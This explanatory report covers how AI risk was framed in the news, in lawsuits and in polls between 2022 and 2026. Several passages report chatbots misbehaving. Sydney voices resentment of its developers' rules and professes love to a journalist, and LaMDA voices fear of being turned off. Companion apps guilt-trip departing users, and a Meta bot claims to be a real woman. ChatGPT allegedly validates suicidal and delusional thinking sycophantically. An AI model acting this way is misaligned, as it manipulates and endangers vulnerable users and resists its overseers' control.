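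Price suggests commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a crude safety standard for AI. Even a one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, and a one percent chance amounts to 80 million.

This reasoning has a weakness that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a large enough disaster justifies action at any probability, anyone can demand anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are "very far from tiny", but those figures are judgements rather than measurements, and sceptics dispute them. His principle requires sceptics to explain why they are so confident, and it's a good argument for studying the risk. It doesn't by itself justify a pause, which would also have drawbacks, such as delaying medical research.

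Other critics suspected the motives of the people giving the warnings. A company that calls its product potentially apocalyptic also implies that it is extremely powerful. Nature's editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

The charge is most plausible for the company heads, who signed the extinction statement and went on building. Even for them, the part about regulation fits poorly, because Altman had just asked the Senate for regulation and supported licences for makers of the largest models, though a critic could reply that licences would keep out smaller competitors. The charge fits Hinton less well, since he had left the industry, and hardly fits Yudkowsky, who wanted to shut down large training runs. Even if a company profits from a warning, the warning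 can still be true.

The same editorial also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from immediate harms. Price thinks the two kinds of risk are connected and that regulators should deal with both.

### British headlines in early 2023

In the best-known count from these months, *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) searched a database of British news for terms such as "ChatGPT", "OpenAI" and "artificial intelligence". They kept the 671 headlines from 1 January to 30 May 2023 that contained one of the terms and belonged to articles clearly about AI. They then grouped similar headlines into six themes, without starting from a fixed list of categories.

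| Theme | Headlines | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impending danger | 248 | 37 |
| Explanation or information | 173 | 26 |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13 |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11 |
| Experiments by journalists | 28 | 4 |
| Humour | 24 | 4 |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5 |

The "negative capabilities" theme mostly concerned failures that had already happened, such as the wrong answer in Google's advertisement for Bard. This theme and "impending danger" together accounted for 48 percent of the headlines. The Daily Star and The Times had the highest shares of danger headlines, at 50 and 47 percent, and the Daily Mail had the lowest, at 29 percent. Left-wing and right-wing papers did not clearly differ, though some samples were small.

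These figures cover more than talk of extinction, because "impending danger" included any serious harm that might be coming. Roe and Perkins give three examples: a claim that AI puts a quarter of jobs at risk, Musk's warning of "annihilation", and Altman's warning to US senators of "significant harm". They did not count extinction separately. It is unlikely to have appeared in much more than 37 percent of the headlines, and the true share was probably far lower. Ryazanov and colleagues found that a quarter of the sentences presenting AI as dangerous concerned extinction. If the same were true of the danger headlines, about 9 percent of all the headlines would have concerned it, but headlines and sentences may well differ.

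The study also can't show whether the pause letter changed the framing. The number of headlines rose from 127 in March to 178 in April and 195 in May, but Roe and Perkins did not break the themes down by month. They stopped collecting headlines on the day the extinction statement came out, so they missed nearly all the coverage of the most prominent warning.

Studies that did separate long-term or existential risk found that it was a minority theme. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish articles by whether their core argument concerned long-term risk, short-term risk or neither, and most concerned neither. From January 2023, articles about short-term risk increased sharply and those about long-term risk more modestly. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, existential risks appeared in 6.7 percent of the North American articles about AI's negative effects and 9.0 percent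 of the European ones. Extinction may still have dominated the news for a few days at a time.

### Whether the framing receded in 2024

Many people remember 2024 as the year when the alarm died down. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of the year by a longtime critic of the warnings, says that "AI panic reached a peak and then fell down" and presents the fight over California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, as a cautionary tale. This account is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much alarm there was.

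The available counts all show a decline, but none measures discussion of extinction separately. In April 2024, The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024) reported that mentions of OpenAI had largely disappeared from television news. That could mean less talk of extinction, but it could equally mean fewer stories about product launches or about Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues also measured a decline from early 2024, but for generative AI as a whole.

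Readers probably saw the extinction framing less often in 2024 than in mid-2023. But nobody seems to have measured whether its share of AI coverage also fell, so we can't conclude that journalists had come to find it less convincing.

The warnings continued. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped lead research on controlling superhuman AI, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

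### The book and the superintelligence statement of 2025

On 16 September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They made much the same case as Yudkowsky had in Time, at greater length and for readers with no technical background, and again called for an international ban. The book became a New York Times bestseller. Its publisher quoted praise from Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry, both well outside Yudkowsky's usual readership. Some reviewers saw the book as an urgent warning, while others saw a chain of analogies that never proved its main claim.

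The Future of Life Institute then issued a new appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence. It became public on 22 October 2025, though the institute's website dates it 22 September. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. The introduction listed extinction after other dangers, such as economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and control.

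| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | A six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk a global priority | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| Signatures | 31,810 | More than 350 at launch | 134,015 |
| Prominent signatories | Musk, Wozniak, Bengio | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei | Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon |
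| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

The signature totals are a poor measure of how support changed. The two Future of Life Institute appeals were open to the public and kept collecting signatures long after publication, while the Center for AI Safety invited experts to sign and verified their identities.

The change in who signed is more informative. In May 2023, the news was that the people building AI shared the fear. In October 2025, the heads of the leading companies did not sign, and the signatories wanted to prohibit superintelligence, which several of those companies openly hoped to build. The 2025 statement is therefore harder to dismiss as advertising for the industry, although a sceptic could still object that its signatories took the companies' predictions about superintelligence at face value. Hinton had opposed a pause in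 2023 but signed the 2025 call for a ban, which would not cover less powerful AI.

The 2025 signatories also came from a much wider political range. They included Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Much of the coverage focused on this unusual alliance and on Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan. Governments responded less than they had two years earlier. Britain had held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park within six months of the extinction statement, but no government adopted the proposed ban in the remaining weeks of 2025.

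The press still covered the subject. In October 2025, the Fox News column *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* discussed a New York Times essay headed "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", in which Bengio described losing sleep over the thought that an AI might design a lethal virus. No count shows how the amount of coverage compared with that of 2023.

Search figures are also inconclusive. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025 and dropped as suddenly on 2 August, six weeks before the book came out. Public interest rarely starts and stops that sharply, so automated searches or a fault in the data may be a better explanation.

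Individual warnings could reach far more people by 2026. Fortune reported that a post by Jacob Coxon that September, very similar to Leike's, passed 100 million views within days. But when the Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned that February, warning that "the world is in peril", his resignation drew only about one million views in its first two days. Because the two counts differ so much, views of a single post are weak evidence of how widely people shared the fear.

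## Manipulation, emotional dependence and suicide

In 2022 and early 2023, news outlets mostly treated stories about people who grew attached to a chatbot as curiosities. By late 2025, such attachment was central to wrongful-death lawsuits. The cases themselves are a better guide to this change than the counts of news coverage described earlier. Those counts mostly miss it because emotional dependence was among the least reported harms up to October 2024, and few of them go much further.

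### LaMDA, Sydney and a death in Belgium

In June 2022, the Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Google had asked him to test whether LaMDA produced hateful language. When he asked about its fears, it answered that it was deeply afraid of being turned off. Lemoine published a transcript he had edited and assembled from several sessions. Google said its reviewers had found no evidence for his claim, suspended him for breaching confidentiality, and dismissed him in July.

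Most AI researchers who commented agreed with Google, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the former heads of Google's AI ethics team, wrote in the Washington Post that they had warned the company that people would see a mind behind fluent text. Their warning was about users, but much of the public argument was about whether the machine could suffer.

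In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the New York Times talked for about two hours with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. The chatbot, which Microsoft had code-named Sydney, wrote that it was tired of its developers' rules. Then it told Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife.

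Roose worried that such systems would "learn how to influence human users", perhaps into harming themselves or others, and wrote that he no longer saw factual errors as their biggest problem. Other commentators treated the conversation as evidence of a botched product launch or as an early sign of loss of control. Sceptics pointed out that Roose had steered the chatbot towards dark material. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. A day after the article appeared, the company limited conversations to five exchanges.

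On 28 March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and had confided for six weeks in a chatbot named Eliza on an app called Chai. His widow, who also stayed anonymous, showed the newspaper some of the messages and said he would still be alive without them. According to her, the chatbot had acted jealous of her and gone along with his talk of suicide. The company behind the app added a message telling users in crisis where to find help.

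A Belgian minister called the death a serious precedent, and several Belgian academics published an open letter about "manipulative AI". But the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause in AI training that same week, and international debate soon turned to much more powerful systems than the one Pierre had used.

### The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. Google had recently rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

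Garcia alleged that the chatbots had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship, posed as real people (including a therapist), and failed to get him help when he mentioned suicide. The company expressed sympathy but said that Setzer had rewritten some of the most explicit answers himself, which the service allowed. If so, parts of the log do not show what the program itself produced.

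In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and declined at that point to treat a chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The two sides had settled by early 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots contributed to Setzer's death.

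Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, since Harrison Dupré also describes serious revenue problems. On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had bid more than $32 million for the platform. The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and needs court approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

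Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it about suicide. They allege it validated his thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him harmful information. They also allege OpenAI could have cut off such conversations automatically, as it does with requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

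OpenAI responded in court in November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts several years before he began using it.

The factual claims on both sides could be true. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still do what the parents allege in other messages. The chatbot could also have worsened suicidal thoughts that existed before. A court would need the full log to judge that, and the public has mainly seen the parts each side chose to quote.

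At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13 lawsuits, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported 12. Grouping the cases lets one judge handle the questions they share, but it doesn't decide who is right.

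The plaintiffs' motion described eight of these cases, five of which involved deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of those who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Only two of the eight cases involved minors, although the public came to associate the issue mainly with teenagers.

A separate federal lawsuit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his paranoid delusions. In another procedural ruling, a judge refused in 2026 to pause the lawsuit for a parallel state case, Courthouse News reported.

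Focal News, a small local outlet, reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that the number of coordinated cases had reached 33 by December 2026, though this figure is hard to confirm. One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a fifteen-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that conversations about ancient Greek ideas of happiness had convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) presents it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

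### Meta's rules and teenagers' use of companions

Twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. One passage permitted them to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, and called such examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

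Meta's own staff had written and approved the rules, so the company could hardly say that its chatbots' behaviour had surprised it, as Microsoft could about Sydney and Google about Gemini's pictures. The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children, though. Reuters also reported the death of a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairments. He fell while hurrying to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was a real woman and given him an address.

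Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for company vary widely. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion at least once and that 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. A third of the users had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person, but about 80 percent of users spent more time with real friends than with companions.

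The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans of the same ages that autumn. It found that 64 percent used chatbots, but only 9 percent used Character.AI, and 12 percent had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Much of the gap is probably because Common Sense Media asked about "companions" and counted anyone who had ever tried one, while Pew asked about particular products and purposes. Even 12 percent would be more than two million American teenagers, but neither survey measured whether the conversations harmed them.

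### How a long conversation could cause harm

Plaintiffs and many of the researchers who study these cases describe roughly the same process:

1. The conversation becomes very long. A language model works out each answer from the text in front of it, which includes the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Suppose the instructions run to 1,000 words. They make up half of that text when the conversation is also 1,000 words long, and 1 percent when it reaches 99,000. A model can learn to give instructions extra weight, but it also tends to continue whatever pattern the conversation has set.
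2. Memory carries the relationship over. Some chatbots store facts from earlier conversations and add them to new ones. Starting a new chat then no longer gives the user a fresh start, and the chatbot can seem like a friend who knows their secrets.
3. Sycophancy reinforces what the user already thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. A user who takes this as independent confirmation may state the belief more strongly, and the chatbot then agrees with the stronger version.
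4. Safeguards weaken. A chatbot may suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide but respond less safely after hundreds of messages. OpenAI acknowledged this problem on the day the Raines sued.
5. The user withdraws from other people. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night loses sleep and sees less of friends who might disagree.

There is evidence for each of these effects, but nobody has established how often they combine or whether they combined in any particular death. The illness can also come first. A person who is becoming unwell may sleep badly, avoid friends and therefore talk to a chatbot all night, and the chat log might look much the same as if the chatbot had started the process.

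A 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had a similar limitation. For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT daily. The researchers randomly assigned each person a text or voice version and a type of conversation. Those who used ChatGPT most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so it's unclear whether heavy use caused loneliness or lonely people used it more.

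Manipulation is a more serious charge than sycophancy because it implies that a product works against its user for its maker's benefit. The evidence is stronger for companion apps than for general chatbots. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that when users said goodbye, popular companion apps responded with guilt or another emotional tactic in more than a third of cases. ChatGPT's sycophancy could be an unintended result of training on users' ratings. OpenAI would be harder to defend if it noticed the sycophancy and left it in place because people kept coming back, which is roughly what several plaintiffs allege.

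### The label "AI psychosis"

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. The phrase "AI psychosis" spread in the summer of 2025, after several American publications described users who came to believe they were prophets or that a chatbot had become conscious. The New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness who spent three weeks convinced that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary mathematical formula. He later sued OpenAI.

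"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Psychosis can involve delusions (fixed false beliefs), hallucinations and disordered thinking, but the published accounts describe mostly delusions. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he began reading these stories. It never came, he said in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?*

Torous objects that people now apply the label to any case involving a chatbot, which obscures any genuine cases of AI-induced psychosis. News reports may also omit a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts. He and two colleagues proposed distinguishing four roles a chatbot can play.

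| Role | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catalyst | The chatbot triggers symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis | Possible, but very hard to prove from news reports |
| Amplifier | It makes an existing illness worse | A patient who was managing well stays up all night in a pretend romance |
| Co-author | It encourages risky acts as a shared story develops | The man who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021, planning to kill the queen |
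| Object | It becomes the subject of the delusion | A person developing schizophrenia decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers |

If chatbots often act as catalysts, anyone might be in danger, but if they mostly amplify existing illness, the priority is to protect people who are already vulnerable. Torous believes that the catalyst role is very rare and the other three are more common. But he doesn't dismiss the danger, and points out that a television never answers a viewer who thinks it is talking to them, while a chatbot does.

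Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist who worked at a San Francisco hospital, wrote in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people hospitalised that year after losing touch with reality because of AI, though he thought AI was rarely the only factor. San Francisco may well have unusually many heavy users, and doctors elsewhere may not ask about chatbots, which could explain why he saw more cases than some other psychiatrists.

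Clinical records give some support to both views. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched Danish psychiatric notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often through delusions, suicidality or self-harm. These people were already psychiatric patients, so the figure is weak evidence on whether chatbots act as catalysts. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues described a more likely example of a catalyst, in which a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat log, the chatbot reassured her that she was not crazy. But she was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

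### What the news reports contained

In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) examined how the press reported such cases. They searched Google News in English and French for terms such as "AI chatbot" together with "suicide", "psychosis" or "delusion", and screened the first 100 results of each search. They kept 71 articles that described specific cases, 36 in total. Two coders then recorded what each article contained, leaving some items blank.

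| What the article reported | Articles | Articles coded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide death as the outcome | 35 | 61 |
| Psychiatric hospitalisation as the outcome | 12 | 61 |
| Chat logs or screenshots as the main evidence | 34 | 61 |
| Police or medical documents as the main evidence | 1 | 61 |
| The AI's behaviour as the main cause | 45 | 61 |
| A lawsuit | 42 | 45 |
| A call for regulation | 51 | 60 |

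These figures count articles, although the paper's abstract calls the 61 articles cases. A death reported by five newspapers could count five times, so the figures don't show that 57 percent of the people harmed died by suicide. The search terms also included "suicide", which made reports of suicide easier to find.

The blanks affect some of the percentages. Lawsuits appear in 93 percent of the articles coded for that item, but the share would be 59 percent if none of the 26 articles left blank mentioned one. The finding on evidence is more robust, because only one article relied mainly on police or medical documents, and such articles would still be a small minority if several of the blanks were among them.

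Reporters were fairly careful in how they described the link between chatbot and harm. The most common term was "alleged", which appeared in 33 of 61 articles, and only five used "caused". But only four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation, and more than half did not establish whether the person had a history of mental illness. The coders judged 29 headlines alarmist. Readers could therefore get a strong impression of cause and effect from an article that never asserted it.

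Press articles about minors were also more likely to concern a death (19 of 21) than those about adults aged 18 to 64 (17 of 35). This probably reflects what makes a teenager's case newsworthy more than the risks at different ages, since Chung and colleagues had no figures on how many people use chatbots safely.

The search went back to November 2022, but every article in the sample was published between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. The sample therefore leaves out the first reports on Setzer, Raine and the Belgian death, and can't be used to show how coverage grew. Google News tends to favour recent pages, which may explain the gap.

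Users often describe a less dramatic problem, which is that they struggle to control their chatbot use. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other for people who feel addicted to chatbots. Their published counts cover roughly half of these posts. About 39 percent of the counted posts concerned self-control, including dependence, relapse and attempts to cut down. Another 5 percent were mainly about damage to mental health or harmful answers, compared with 12 percent about existential risk and AI systems acting on their own.

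A forum for people who feel addicted will contain many posts about addiction, and people in the most serious trouble may not post at all. Language models also did much of the sorting of posts. Even so, the posts suggest that someone who deletes an app and reinstalls it a week later is a more typical unhappy user than someone who becomes delusional, although delusions are much more likely to make the news.

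### A victim, a transcript, a defendant and a remedy

Nearly every element of the later stories had appeared by March 2023. The chatbot Sydney had declared its love for a user, and a widow had blamed another chatbot for her husband's death. The lawsuits combined these elements.

| Case | Victim | Transcript | Defendant | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMDA, 2022 | None, unless the machine could suffer | Edited by Lemoine | None | None agreed |
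| Sydney, 2023 | None, though Roose was unsettled | Published in full | None | Shorter conversations |
| Belgium, 2023 | Anonymous | Extracts seen by a newspaper | None | A crisis message in the app |
| Setzer, 2024 | Named, aged 14 | Extracts in the lawsuit | Character.AI, its founders, Google | Damages and an end to the use of his data |
| Raine, 2025 | Named, aged 16 | Long extracts in the lawsuit | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Damages, age checks, parental controls, automatic cut-offs |

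A lawsuit has to contain roughly the four parts of a frame in Entman's sense. The plaintiff must describe an injury, say who caused it, explain why that was wrong and ask the court for a remedy. Reporters who covered the Setzer and Raine lawsuits therefore started with a complete frame, a family willing to speak and messages they could quote. Parents later gave much the same account at congressional hearings and to the state lawmakers who wrote companion-chatbot laws.

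This also made the early coverage one-sided. A complaint is the plaintiff's version of events, and lawyers choose the most damaging messages to quote. The Raines' allegations made news in August, but OpenAI's detailed reply came three months later. OpenAI could have published more of the chat log sooner, but releasing a dead teenager's private conversations would have looked callous.

Transcripts also made these cases different from earlier complaints about technology and young people. Parents who blame social media for a death usually have to argue that thousands of posts had a cumulative effect, while parents who blame a chatbot can point to a single sentence that a company's product wrote to their child. This makes the harm much easier to understand, although a shocking sentence doesn't prove what caused a death.

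By late 2026, other companies and plaintiffs were involved. A family accused Google's Gemini of helping a thirteen-year-old girl plan her suicide, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI over what they call unfounded safety claims, with particular attention to children and parents. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to make users dependent. The same lawsuits cover dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and "rogue" AI agents that commit computer crimes, so false information and loss of control are now further charges in cases largely about harm to users.

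## What people told pollsters they feared

Americans became much more concerned about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, and about half have been more concerned than excited ever since. Fear that AI would end the human race, however, had declined by late 2024 and rose again in 2025.

Few of these polls were about chatbots alone. Most pollsters asked about "artificial intelligence", which also covers facial recognition, driverless cars and software that screens job applicants. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues found in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that only a third of American adults had ever used a chatbot as of August 2024.

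The pollsters also find their respondents in different ways. Pew Research Center invites people at randomly chosen addresses, YouGov uses volunteers from its online panel, and Quinnipiac University phones random numbers. Following one pollster's question over time is therefore safer than comparing figures from different pollsters.

### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center has the longest record. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table combines its earlier surveys with the latest one, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

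| Survey dates | Respondents | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 November 2021 | 10,260 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 11,004 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 11,201 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 5,410 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 5,023 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Pew changed its wording once, after asking about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021. The change probably made little difference, since the result was almost the same a year later.

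Nearly all of the increase in concern came in the eight months before August 2023. Pew first reported this rise in *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). Pew's Alec Tyson called it "a notable shift in public opinion", according to TechNewsWorld (2023). The share with mixed feelings fell by ten points and the share who were mostly excited fell by five, so the most common change was probably from mixed feelings to concern.

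The December 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most people had not yet tried it. By the next survey, they could have read about Bing's declaration of love, the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. Pew did not ask the question in between, so this series can't show which of these events, if any, affected people's answers.

Poll results on overall concern about AI have stayed within two points of each other since 2023. The margin of error was 1.6 points in 2024 and 2025, so there is no sign of a change. Yet the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2025, according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025).

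The flat total hides opposite trends among younger and older adults.

| More concerned than excited (%) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| August 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| June 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group in 2023. It then rose another 13 points among adults under 30 but fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults had been the least worried group, but by 2026 a majority of them were more concerned than excited.

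Americans are also unusually worried by international standards. When Pew asked the same question in 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States and Italy but only 16 percent in South Korea.

### Concern about human extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

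| Survey dates | Respondents | Concerned (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46 |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46 |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43 |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36 |
| March 2025 | – | 37 |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43 |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45 |

YouGov ran its first poll days after the pause letter, and people on social media complained that the poll was leading. Before asking about extinction, it had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second poll that began with human extinction in general, listed AI among nine possible causes, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. Ten percent chose that answer, but the share who were concerned about AI ending humanity stayed at 46 percent.

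Most of the later polls have a margin of error of about four points, so two of them must differ by more than roughly √(4² + 4²), or 5.7 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By this standard, the fall from 46 to 36 percent was real. YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June, which only just passes. A further reading of 45 percent in YouGov's *Survey* (2026), nine points above the low of late 2024, makes the rise more convincing.

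Other fears rose along with fear of extinction. YouGov repeated several other questions, and respondents expressed more worry on all of them in June 2025 than at the end of 2024.

| Share of respondents (%) | December 2024 | June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36 | 43 | 45 |
| Expect AI to have negative effects on society | 34 | 47 | 46 |
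| Have little or no trust in AI to give accurate information | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Have little or no trust in AI to make unbiased decisions | 52 | 57 | 56 |
| Have little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 58 | 67 | 64 |
| Workers concerned about losing their job, hours or pay to AI | 28 | 35 | 36 |

The December 2024 sample may have been a little more relaxed about AI than the public. In December, 28 percent of workers told YouGov they were concerned about their jobs, down from 34 percent in August. But the low figure for extinction is hard to attribute to chance, since YouGov got almost the same figure in March. The simplest reading is that Americans became more negative about AI in general during the first half of 2025, including about extinction.

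Fear of extinction and general concern about AI can also differ within a single year, so a poll on one can't be used to measure the other. In April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end humanity, twice the share among those aged 65 and over. That summer, Pew asked about AI in daily life and found the opposite pattern, with older people much more likely to be mostly concerned.

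### How the wording changes the answer

People often misread YouGov's 46 percent as the share of Americans who expect AI to kill everyone. In the same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, asked 2,444 American adults more precise questions and got much lower figures. The table compares its results with YouGov's, including those from YouGov's *Survey* (2025), a poll of 1,128 adults on 14–16 August 2025.

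| What people said about AI and human extinction | Pollster and date | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are very or somewhat concerned about it | YouGov, April 2023 | 46 |
| It is very or somewhat likely, with no time limit | YouGov, April 2023 | 44 |
| It is at least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 22 |
| It is at least moderately likely within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 9 |
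| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16 |
| AI is the single likeliest cause | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 4 |

Depending on which of these questions is asked, between 40 and 460 of every 1,000 Americans would count as fearing extinction from AI. The same person can consistently be among the 460 but not the 40. Suppose a woman puts the chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years at 5 percent, and the chance that nuclear war does so at 10 percent. She could well be very concerned about AI, because even a 5 percent chance of everyone's death is alarming. She would also call that outcome unlikely and name nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction.

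Rethink Priorities notes that "concerned" can refer to how likely an event seems, how bad it would be, or how anxious a person feels. When it asked about anxiety, 72 percent said they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all in their daily lives, and fewer than 10 percent worried a lot, which suggests that few people dwelt on the subject.

Only part of the gap is due to wording. Rethink Priorities used a different online panel and asked whether extinction was "moderately" rather than "somewhat" likely. But the same respondents answered for both 10 and 50 years, so the longer period alone more than doubled the share.

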